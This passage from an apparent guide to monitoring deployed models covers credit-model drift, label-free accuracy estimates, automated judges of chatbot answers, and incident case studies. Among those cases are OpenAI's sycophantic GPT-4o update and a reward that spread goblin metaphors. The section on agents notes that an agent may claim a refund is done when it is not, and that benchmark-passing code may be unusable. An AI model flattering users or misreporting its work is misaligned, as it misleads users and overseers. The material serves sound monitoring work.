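Suppose students make up 10% of borrowers and the model correctly estimates that 15% of them will default, compared with 5% of other borrowers. After the lender advertises at universities, students make up 30%. The PSI for student status is 0.27, high enough to suggest rebuilding the model, and the average estimated default rate rises from 6% to 8%. But if students still default at 15% and others at 5%, the estimates are as reliable as before. The lender may have to set aside more money for losses, but it doesn't need a new model.

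Now suppose the share of students stays at 10%, but interest rates rise and default rates increase by half, to 22.5% for students and 7.5% for everyone else. The overall default rate is now 9%, but the model still predicts 6%. The PSI is zero for student status and would be close to zero for any other input whose distribution hadn't changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that this can happen with models that predict which customers in arrears will repay, since the population may look stable while inflation or interest rates make repayment harder.

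It helps to monitor the score as well as the inputs, because a change in an input that the model barely uses will hardly affect the score. But the average score alone isn't enough, since the effects of shifts in two inputs can cancel each other out.

### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, 10% of the borrowers it gives a 10% chance of default will default. The lender can then estimate how many of the model's predictions are right before it knows which borrowers default. In the following example, the model predicts a default when the probability is above 50%.

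| Borrower | Estimated chance of default | Prediction | Chance that the prediction is right |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | 2% | Repays | 98% |
| B | 5% | Repays | 95% |
| C | 10% | Repays | 90% |
| D | 30% | Repays | 70% |
| E | 60% | Defaults | 60% |

The average of the last column is 82.6%, so the lender expects about 4.1 of the five predictions to be right. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) proves that this average is an unbiased estimate of accuracy when the scores are calibrated. In the paper's experiments, the average often did better than more complicated methods, although the best choice varied greatly from case to case.

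Five predictions are far too few in practice. With 200 predictions in the same proportions, chance alone would typically make the true accuracy differ from the estimate by about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for 2,000 predictions.

Accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most to a lender. The five estimates add up to 1.07 expected defaults, but the model predicts a default only for borrower E, who contributes 0.6 of them. It would be expected to identify only 56% of defaults, despite its estimated accuracy of 83%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) gives a general formula for such estimates. For each prediction, the formula calculates the result if the borrower defaults and the result if they repay, weights the two by their probabilities, and averages over all predictions. The accuracy estimate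 can be wrong by no more than the average calibration error, so if the probabilities are off by three percentage points on average, the estimate is off by at most three points.

When the mix of applicants changes, the probabilities may need recalibrating. Białek and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They train a second model to tell old applicants from new ones. If it finds that an old applicant closely resembles the new ones, that applicant gets a greater weight.
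2. They recalibrate the scores on the old applicants, whose outcomes are known, using these weights.
3. They apply the corrected probabilities to the new applicants and estimate performance.

In tests on more than 900 combinations of US census datasets and models, this method was more accurate overall than the alternatives. Several of the researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software, so they have an interest in the result. The method also needs past applicants who resemble the new ones. If the lender has never lent to students, it cannot estimate how often they default by weighting past borrowers differently.

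*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calibrates the scores separately for each predicted class, such as "repays" and "defaults", to reduce bias between them. It finds that combining several measures of confidence gave the most reliable estimates.

### When these estimates fail

All these methods can fail if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Suppose interest rates rise and the true chances of default for borrowers A to E become 4%, 10%, 20%, 55% and 80%. Their applications haven't changed, so the model gives the same scores and the estimated accuracy stays at 82.6%, but the true accuracy falls to 78.2%. The expected number of defaults among the four borrowers whom the model predicts will repay nearly doubles, from 0.47 to 0.89. Weighting past borrowers differently doesn't help, because their outcomes come from a time when rates were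 lower.

A data fault can have the same effect. Leest and colleagues used weighting to estimate the performance of a model that predicts which music-streaming customers will cancel. They measured performance with F1, the combined score also used to compare guard models. When they increased the share of inactive users, the estimate was off by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead set the recorded activity of half the users to zero, imitating a failed match between databases, the error was 0.16. Assuming that nothing had changed gave a smaller error of 0.09.

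Weighting failed because it treated active listeners with missing records as people who had stopped listening and were likely to cancel. A second method, designed for changes in how data is recorded, had an error of 0.05 after the database fault but 0.41 when users really became less active. An operator therefore has to run the data checks before trusting either estimate. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change in older data with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates in their tests, but they had planted the faults themselves, and their method needs records of what went wrong in the data pipeline.

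Collecting a few real outcomes early would expose some of these errors. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) describes a method that tracks gradual changes from one batch to the next and selects cases to label when its performance estimate becomes too uncertain. This would suit a fraud model, because an investigator can examine a suspicious payment this week, but not the lender's model, because no expert can look up whether someone will default next year.

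### Measuring performance when outcomes arrive

After the 12 months, the lender can compare predictions with results. If 100 borrowers have an average estimated risk of 5%, the lender expects five defaults, but by chance alone the number would vary between one and nine about 97% of the time. With 10,000 borrowers, it would usually be between 457 and 543. These ranges assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession many default together, so the real ranges are wider.

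Default rates are comparable only between loans of the same age. Suppose 1% of loans default within three months and 5% within a year. If half of a lender's loans are three months old and half are a year old, the overall default rate is 3%. If the lender then makes many new loans, the rate falls even though the model is no better. To avoid being misled, the lender can group loans by the month they started and compare the groups' default rates at three, six and 12 months.

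This also gives an earlier warning. If 1.6% of a new group default within three months instead of the expected 1%, the lender can investigate nine months before the final figures arrive. Early defaults may have different causes, such as fraud, so the early figure can't replace the full year's result. CUSUM or a sequential test can combine evidence from successive groups (see "How alert thresholds are set"). Separate results for different kinds of borrower can reveal errors that don't show in the average (see "Monitoring bias between groups").

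Analysts can compare the number of defaults with the number predicted to check whether the predictions are too high or too low overall. To check how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, they often use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

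### When using the model changes the outcomes

If the model wrongly refuses thousands of students who would have repaid, the lender's records will contain no evidence of the mistake, because refused applicants never receive a loan. Retraining on the same records won't correct it. The model's AUROC may also be lower among approved borrowers than it would be among all applicants, because the lender has already refused many of the applicants whose defaults were easiest to predict.

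The lender could approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If it would normally refuse 500 applicants a week and approves 2% of them at random, it makes ten extra loans a week, or 520 a year. Each of these borrowers represents 50 such applicants in the analysis. If 20% default at an average cost of £3,000, the experiment costs about £312,000 a year before any income from interest. Some of the borrowers are also likely to struggle with the debt. Smaller loans would reduce the harm, but people may repay a small loan more reliably than the one they asked for.

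Loans that officers approve in borderline cases are cheaper evidence, but biased. Officers may choose applicants for reasons missing from the data, such as a convincing explanation of an old debt, so the people they approve may not represent everyone with the same score.

Successful hospital care can make a model look less accurate, just as a loan officer's phone call can by preventing a default. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40 of them would return without extra care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for all 100, and these appointments prevent half of the returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the share of correct flags appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model was correct about the risk.

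Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, study this problem with a model that predicts such returns. Their remedy starts by asking what would happen to each patient with and without follow-up, and monitoring the predictions for each case separately. They compare three criteria for raising an alert:

- The average share of correct predictions falls below a limit. This is the easiest to explain, but it can hide worse results for some patients.
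- The share of correct predictions falls below a limit in any of several groups chosen in advance. This detects more changes, but it needs more data and has to allow for the number of groups tested.
- The predicted risk is too extreme for any kind of patient by more than a set margin. This can detect problems soonest, but an alert may concern a very small group or a fault that the model has had from the start.

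The data can come from ordinary care or from an experiment that assigns follow-up at random. With data from ordinary care, analysts have to adjust for why some patients received follow-up. If patients of a certain kind had a 25% chance of not receiving it, each of them who didn't counts four times. The adjustment is impossible if doctors always follow up with the highest-risk patients, because no similar patients went without follow-up. Random assignment avoids this problem, but it withholds extra care from some people who might need it. Withholding care is easier to justify when the hospital has too few appointments for everyone.

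Retraining can make the distortion worse. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) explains that a model retrained on patients who benefited from follow-up care can underestimate the risk for future patients who don't receive it. Doctors may then stop offering follow-up to the kind of patients it helped. Recording who received follow-up and giving the model that information allows it to predict risk both with and without follow-up.

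In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly adjust a model as its predictions change people's behaviour. They prove that the risk stays within a chosen limit throughout if their assumptions hold, and they tested the method on predictions of credit default. The method could help when applicants change their behaviour to get a better score, but it wouldn't reveal whether refused applicants would have repaid.

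### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With an alert threshold of 6, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, yet raised alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight patients with alerts had sepsis.

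*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that independent studies of the first version elsewhere found AUROC values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that several of Epic's models performed worse and less consistently in hospitals than the company had reported.

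Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt using their own patients' data. In February 2026, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published a test on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. All four had adapted the model before using it. To compare them, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis:

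| Result for version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Score threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the second version did better at every one. But the right threshold still depended on the hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

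The number of false alarms depends on how the hospital counts them. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients developed sepsis at some point during their stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and only 3% of the scores above the threshold came within the 12 hours before sepsis began. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were false.

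The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. Counting those patients as missed would lower the share of Michigan's sepsis cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%. That is still higher than the 33% in the 2021 study, but the two studies covered different patients and are not directly comparable.

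An alert is most useful if it comes before doctors recognise the problem. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order, depending on the hospital.

Even these results may be too favourable, because the alerts could have influenced the outcomes. The study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and tests for infection. An alert that prompted those orders could have helped a patient meet the definition, and then been counted as correct. A large distortion is less likely because recorded sepsis rates did not change significantly after the new model arrived, and the hospitals had already used alerts from the old one. A shadow run of both versions would have been a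 better test, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

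## Monitoring the quality of generated answers and agent work

The lender can count its model's mistakes because it eventually learns whether each borrower repaid, but the retailer has no later outcome that shows whether its assistant gave a good answer. Dozens of differently worded replies to a question about a broken kettle could be acceptable, and a reply can also be partly right, or correct but too vague to help.

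*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes this problem for agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. "We ship to that address in three days" can be true of one business and false of another. A business may also want its agent to ask for an order number before an email address, so a reply with no factual errors can still break the procedure. Other faults appear only over a whole conversation, such as asking again for details the customer has already given.

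Operators combine several indirect measures of a system's error rate. They rerun a fixed set of test questions, have a language model, called an automated judge, grade a sample of real answers, and track users' ratings and repeated questions. For agents, they also count completed tasks and examine the record of each agent's steps. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of respondents had people check their agents' work, 52% used automated judges and 42% used fixed rules.

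### A fixed set of daily test questions

The retailer could write 200 questions with agreed answers and ask the live assistant all of them every morning. Since the questions stay the same, a change in the results can't come from a change in what customers ask.

The retailer can also compare the results question by question, which makes a small set more informative. Suppose the assistant gets 190 of 200 questions right on Monday and 180 of 200 on Tuesday. If the questions were different each day, chance would produce a fall this large about 3% of the time. But if the questions were the same, and 12 went from right to wrong while only two went from wrong to right, chance would produce such a lopsided split about 0.6% of the time.

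Small test sets still miss small declines. Marginlab runs Anthropic's Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day to track its quality. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the share of tasks solved has to change by about 13.8 percentage points for one day's result to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 tasks and 2.3 points for the 1,400 tasks run over four weeks. The instruction to keep messages short, which Anthropic withdrew from Claude Code after four days, had lowered one test score by 3%. A tracker of this size would need several weeks to detect a drop that small.

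The test questions should pass through the same servers, search step and instructions as customers' questions, since a test on a separate copy can't detect a fault in the live system. The retailer also has to update the expected answers when its policies change. It should hide some of the questions from its engineers, who might otherwise improve the assistant's answers only to the questions they can see.

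### Ratings and repeated questions

Most customers never rate an answer. Luo and Gao cite evidence that ratings can be sparse and come mainly from a small group of users, so the share of negative ratings depends on who responds.

Suppose 5% of dissatisfied customers and 1% of satisfied ones leave a rating. If 5% of all customers are dissatisfied, 21% of the ratings are negative. If dissatisfaction rises to 7%, the negative share rises to 27%, which is a useful warning. But if a new page layout halves the share of satisfied customers who respond, the negative share rises from 21% to 34%, although the assistant is no worse. The retailer should therefore monitor how many customers leave ratings as well as which ratings they give.

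Customers also reveal problems without rating anything, for example by rephrasing the same question several times. A rise in these retries is worth investigating, but retry counts miss customers who give up after one bad answer. They may also miss confident wrong answers, because customers believe them.

### How to build an automated judge

A judge needs a grading standard and the evidence to apply it. The retailer could build one in five steps:

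1. Staff define an unacceptable answer and write down examples, including borderline ones.
2. Two people grade each of several hundred real answers independently, and a third settles disagreements.
3. Engineers put the same standard into the judge's instructions, and give it the customer's question, the assistant's answer and the relevant policy.
4. They compare the judge's grades with the human ones, and count separately the bad answers it passes and the good answers it fails.
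5. After launch, staff keep grading a random sample, including answers that the judge passed.

In the case studies in *Measuring Agents in Production*, every team that used an LLM judge also used human reviewers. The teams sent answers to experts when the judge had low confidence. They also checked a random share of the rest, which matters because a judge can be confident and wrong.

Luo and Gao use many narrow judges instead of one that gives an overall grade. One judge looks for invented facts and another checks whether the agent followed the procedure. Each gives a yes-or-no verdict with a reason, and separate rules combine the verdicts. All the judges use the same stored version of the business's facts, so that one doesn't apply a 60-day returns policy while another applies a 30-day policy to the same conversation.

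In production studies, the automated judges' results came closer to an audited human standard over repeated reviews. People and automated judges together did best in both settings where the researchers measured task completion. The studies had no control group, and the human standard needed correcting, so they are stronger evidence that the process is practical than that it caused the improvement.

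An ordinary judge can also only assess the material it receives. If the assistant writes "I have refunded your £90", the judge may approve this even if the payment failed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that gather more evidence and run checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could look up the payment, but the retailer would then have to monitor the judge's tool calls too.

### How well judges agree with people

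If 95% of answers are good, two graders who each passed 95% at random would agree on 90.5% of them. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A judge that agreed with people on 93% of these answers would have a kappa of only about 0.26, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

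Four 2026 studies report kappa for very different tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* covers undesirable behaviour by AI models, and *RECITE* covers revisions of eligibility criteria. *Unjamming Deferrals* tests an assistant that answers students' policy questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* covers replies to users who show signs of psychosis.

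| Study | What the judge graded | Kappa with human graders |
|---|---|---:|
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply shows an undesirable behaviour | 0.71 |
| *RECITE* | Revised criteria, on a scale from 0 to 4 | 0.69 |
| *RECITE* | The same task, as pass or fail | 0.29 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether the retrieved text supports the answer | 0.40 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Whether the answer is correct | 0.14 |
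| *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* | Safety of replies, with three different judge models | 0.56 to 0.75 |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because some studies give partial credit when two grades are close. In *EUDAIMONIA*, people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the judge agreed with them almost as closely. The *RECITE* judge's agreement was within the human range on the five-point scale, but its pass-or-fail agreement was much lower and very uncertain. A retailer that plans an alert on the share of failed answers needs to test the judge on pass-or-fail decisions.

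Errors in one direction are especially awkward because a lenient judge could hide a serious problem behind a good average. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* gave answers an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave them 1.24. In the psychosis study, a majority vote of the three judges reached a kappa of 0.74, slightly below the best single judge, and agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

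Results also depend on the choice of human standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that judges' simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. One judge scored 83% when it had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark by Tan and colleagues in which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%.

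### How many answers to grade

Suppose 95% of the assistant's answers are normally acceptable, and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 93%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If staff grade the answers without error, the number they need is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.93 × 0.07)) / (0.95 − 0.93)]² ≈ 820.

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Among 820 answers, staff would normally find about 41 bad ones, and about 57 after quality falls. Setting the alert at 52 or more bad answers approximately meets both requirements.

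At 100 graded answers a day, collecting this sample takes more than eight days. Larger falls need far fewer answers:

| Acceptable answers fall from 95% to | Graded answers needed, approximately |
|---:|---:|
| 94% | 3,100 |
| 93% | 820 |
| 90% | 150 |
| 85% | 45 |

These figures apply only if the retailer knows the 95% baseline exactly. If the retailer estimates the baseline from a sample of the same size, it needs about 1,740 answers from before the change and 1,740 from after it. The calculation is also for a single test, so a retailer that checks the total every day needs a sequential test (see "How alert thresholds are set").

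The sample has to be random, because staff who read only conversations that ended in a complaint will learn a lot about what goes wrong but very little about how often. But a random sample contains few answers on rare topics. If warranty questions make up 2% of traffic, 820 random answers will include only about 16 on warranties, so the retailer should sample those separately if mistakes there are expensive.

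An automated judge makes large samples affordable. Li puts the cost of grading one answer at about $0.0016 with a strong judge and $0.0002 with a cheap one. At 10,000 answers a day, grading every answer with the strong judge would cost about $16 a day. Using the cheap judge on every answer and the strong one on a random tenth would cost about $3.50.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. The share of answers it fails depends on the true share of bad answers:

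- If 2% are bad, the judge fails 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%.
- If 4% are bad, the judge fails 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4%.

True failures have doubled, but the signal has risen by only a quarter. If the retailer set an alert at twice the signal's normal value, or 13.4%, it would not go off until almost 10% of answers were bad.

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. Here it becomes

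true failure rate = (judge's failure rate − wrongly failed share) / (caught share − wrongly failed share).

In the second case, the corrected rate is (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04, or 4%. The correction removes the bias, but the judge's errors still make the estimate less precise, so more answers are needed. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,440 answers with this judge, compared with about 390 with perfect grading.

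The retailer also has to estimate the judge's error rates, and that can be the larger problem. If the judge wrongly fails ten of 200 answers that people graded as good, its false-failure rate is 5%, give or take about three percentage points. If the true failure rate is 2%, the corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, even if the judge grades millions of answers. Reducing that margin to half a point would take about 10,000 human-graded good answers.

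A change in the failure rate is easier to measure than the rate itself, because the same false-failure rate affects both weeks. If the failure rate the judge reports rises from 6.7% to 8.4%, the true rate has risen by two percentage points (1.7 divided by 0.85). This holds whether the judge wrongly fails 4% or 5% of good answers, as long as the difference between the share of bad answers it fails and the share of good answers it fails is still 0.85. The retailer can therefore trust a trend sooner than an exact failure rate, provided the judge's errors stay stable.

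Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include both sources of uncertainty in a confidence interval. They also suggest grading a small first batch by hand, such as ten good and ten bad answers, and then grading more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the retailer's case, that would mostly be good answers.

### When the assistant or the judge changes

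Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler shows that this assumption can fail badly when an operator replaces the model that writes the answers.

Suppose the retailer's new assistant writes longer answers, and the judge now wrongly fails 7% of good ones instead of 5%. If 2% of all answers are still bad, the judge fails about 8.7%, and the old correction turns this into an estimate that 4.3% are bad. That is more than twice the old assistant's rate, although the true rate hasn't changed.

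Fiedler found a larger discrepancy on biology questions. One judge passed correct answers more often than wrong ones by 53 percentage points when it graded one model, but by 18 points when it graded another. Using the same error rates for both models could even produce a seemingly confident result that the better model is worse. The safest remedy is to have people grade some answers from each new version of the assistant before comparing it with the old one.

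Replacing the judge changes the quality scores even if the assistant stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared Mistral-Small 3.1 and its replacement, version 3.2, as judges of the same set of proposals. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed. Newer judges are not necessarily stricter, according to the study. A retailer using such a judge would see a steady chart and might conclude that quality was steady too.

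In Li's experiments, switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised scores by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could hide a real decline of the same size. The retailer should stay on one version of the judge where the supplier allows it, run the old and new versions on the same answers before switching, and keep the set of human-graded answers described under "Recalibrating after an update".

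### What to monitor in an agent's work

A completed-task rate needs a definition of "completed" that the agent can't meet just by saying the task is done. For a refund, the retailer can check that the right amount reached the right customer. *HAS-Bench* (2026) takes this approach to testing agents that work with people. Wherever possible, it calculates results from the system's final state and the record of steps, and it uses a judge only for questions about language or the quality of the interaction.

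Work that passes an automatic check isn't always usable. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected many of the changes that had passed the benchmark's automated tests. Possible reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to do the task. An operator that relies on automated tests should therefore have experts review a sample of the work that passes.

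Quality figures also depend on which conversations are counted. A customer who closes the window after one message hasn't given the assistant a chance to finish. Luo and Gao put such conversations in a separate category and divide failures by who can fix them. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations, the assistant mishandles 60 despite having the right information, 90 fail because the retailer never supplied the information, and both problems occur in another 20. The assistant's success rate is 92%, because it was at fault in 80 conversations. The coverage rate for the retailer's information is 89%, because information was missing in 110. An engineer has to work on the assistant's faults, and someone has to write the missing policies to improve coverage.

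The record of an agent's steps can show problems even when the agent completes the task. Naveed and colleagues list loops, unnecessary tool calls, invalid inputs to tools and correct answers reached through an unsafe action. If the assistant normally needs four tool calls for a refund and now needs nine, customers may still get their money, but something has probably gone wrong with the order system or the instructions. The retailer could monitor the median number of steps, the share of failed calls and the cost per completed refund. It should compare similar tasks, because more complicated returns also take more steps.

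### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update because offline tests and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers were uneasy (see "Why installation belongs before launch"). The testers worried mainly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement to check their concerns against.

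The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Testing each change alone would not have revealed such an effect.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. It monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem, but all users had the update after one day. A slower staged release would have exposed fewer people in that time (see "Testing the monitors before launch").

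Besides adding tests for sycophancy, OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to improve its trials with users. It also planned an optional early phase in which users could try some models and give direct feedback.

### Three bugs that Anthropic's evaluations missed

The faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025 came from the infrastructure that runs its models. Before and during releases, the company used benchmarks, safety tests, performance measurements, staff checks and small trial groups. It also received complaints from users.

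The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server.

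A second bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. A third, from about the same date, could make the software discard the most likely next word. This bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also lacked continuous quality tests on the live systems and a clear way to trace complaints to particular changes. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which protected customers but slowed the investigation.

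An average over all requests would have been a poor way to detect the first bug anyway. Suppose 95% of answers are normally acceptable, and the wrong server lowers this to 85%. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall figure falls by only 0.08 percentage points, which would take about 460,000 graded answers to detect. A separate sample of ordinary requests on the long-input servers would need only about 45, but the operator has to record which server produced each answer.

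Anthropic opened its investigation in late August, more than three weeks after the first bug began, and deployed the first fix for that bug on 4 September. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), it had measures in place against all known causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September. It later developed more sensitive evaluations and a test for unexpected characters, and promised to run quality tests continuously on live systems.

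### Later cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI received complaints about its programming agent, Codex, around the launch of a new model in September 2025, though its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of trouble. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation. The team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware involved, and tested each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. The team also found a bug that made answers switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

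The team pointed to a mix of smaller problems and changes in behaviour over time, and found no single large fault that explained the complaints. For example, in a growing share of sessions, Codex was summarising its earlier work to free up space, and tests showed that it performed worse the more often it did so within a session. A rise in complaints can therefore be a good reason to investigate without being a reliable measure of how much a model has declined.

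Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Code describes a decline that its tests had partly predicted. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which seemed a good trade-off. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the decline, and most users kept the default even after the company made the setting easier to find.

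In the same period, another experiment and a display change hid the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, so engineers struggled to reproduce it. Anthropic responded by having more staff use the same version as customers, testing every change to the instructions more broadly, and releasing risky changes more gradually.

The published dates show how long each fault lasted before the first fix:

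| Fault | Began | First fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 3 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

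These times include diagnosis and repair, so the detection delays were shorter. The companies chose which incidents to describe, so the table can't show how long such faults usually last.

Some changes in quality cannot be seen in a single answer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was too familiar, a safety researcher suggested checking how often these words appeared. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI did not consider this alarming at first, but the mentions became more frequent with GPT-5.4.

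OpenAI then found the cause by comparing groups of users. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Training had rewarded creature metaphors under that setting, and the metaphors had spread to other settings. OpenAI withdrew the setting in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it needed a separate instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures.

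A judge that graded one answer at a time could reasonably have passed every answer that mentioned a goblin. Counting how often words appear in each new version's answers and comparing the counts with the previous version's takes little compute and needs no judge. It would also flag many harmless changes, such as new product names, so someone would still have to read examples and decide which changes mattered.

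## Monitoring bias between groups

A model can perform well on average and still treat some groups worse than others. To check for this, an operator calculates the same metric for each group and compares the results. The operator can choose from several metrics, which often give conflicting results.

### Three measures on one set of loans

Suppose the lender runs its model on 3,000 past borrowers, 1,000 from each of three groups, and records which of them the model would approve. All of them received loans under an older system, so the lender knows who repaid.

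| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Borrowers the model approves | 800 | 500 | 750 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 920 | 875 | 965 |
| Share of these whom the model refuses | 17% | 46% | 24% |
| Default rate the model predicts | 8% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Actual default rate | 8% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

The selection-rate ratio is a group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. For group B it is 50% / 80%, or 0.63. Some researchers instead use the demographic parity difference, which subtracts one rate from the other and is 30 percentage points here.

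Comparing error rates between groups means comparing people who had the same outcome. Among borrowers who repaid, the model refuses 46% in group B and 17% in group A. A full comparison also includes the opposite error, approving people who default.

Calibration compares the number of defaults the model predicts with the number that occur. The two match for groups A and B, but for group C the model predicts two and a half times as many defaults as occurred.

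With a limit of 0.8, an alert on the selection-rate ratio goes off for group B but not group C, while an alert on calibration goes off for group C but not group B. The lender can't fix this by finding a better model, because the measures conflict. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) cites Chouldechova's 2017 proof that calibration and equal error rates generally can't both hold when the groups' real default rates differ. The lender therefore has to decide before launch which differences matter most, so that it can't later report whichever measure looks best.

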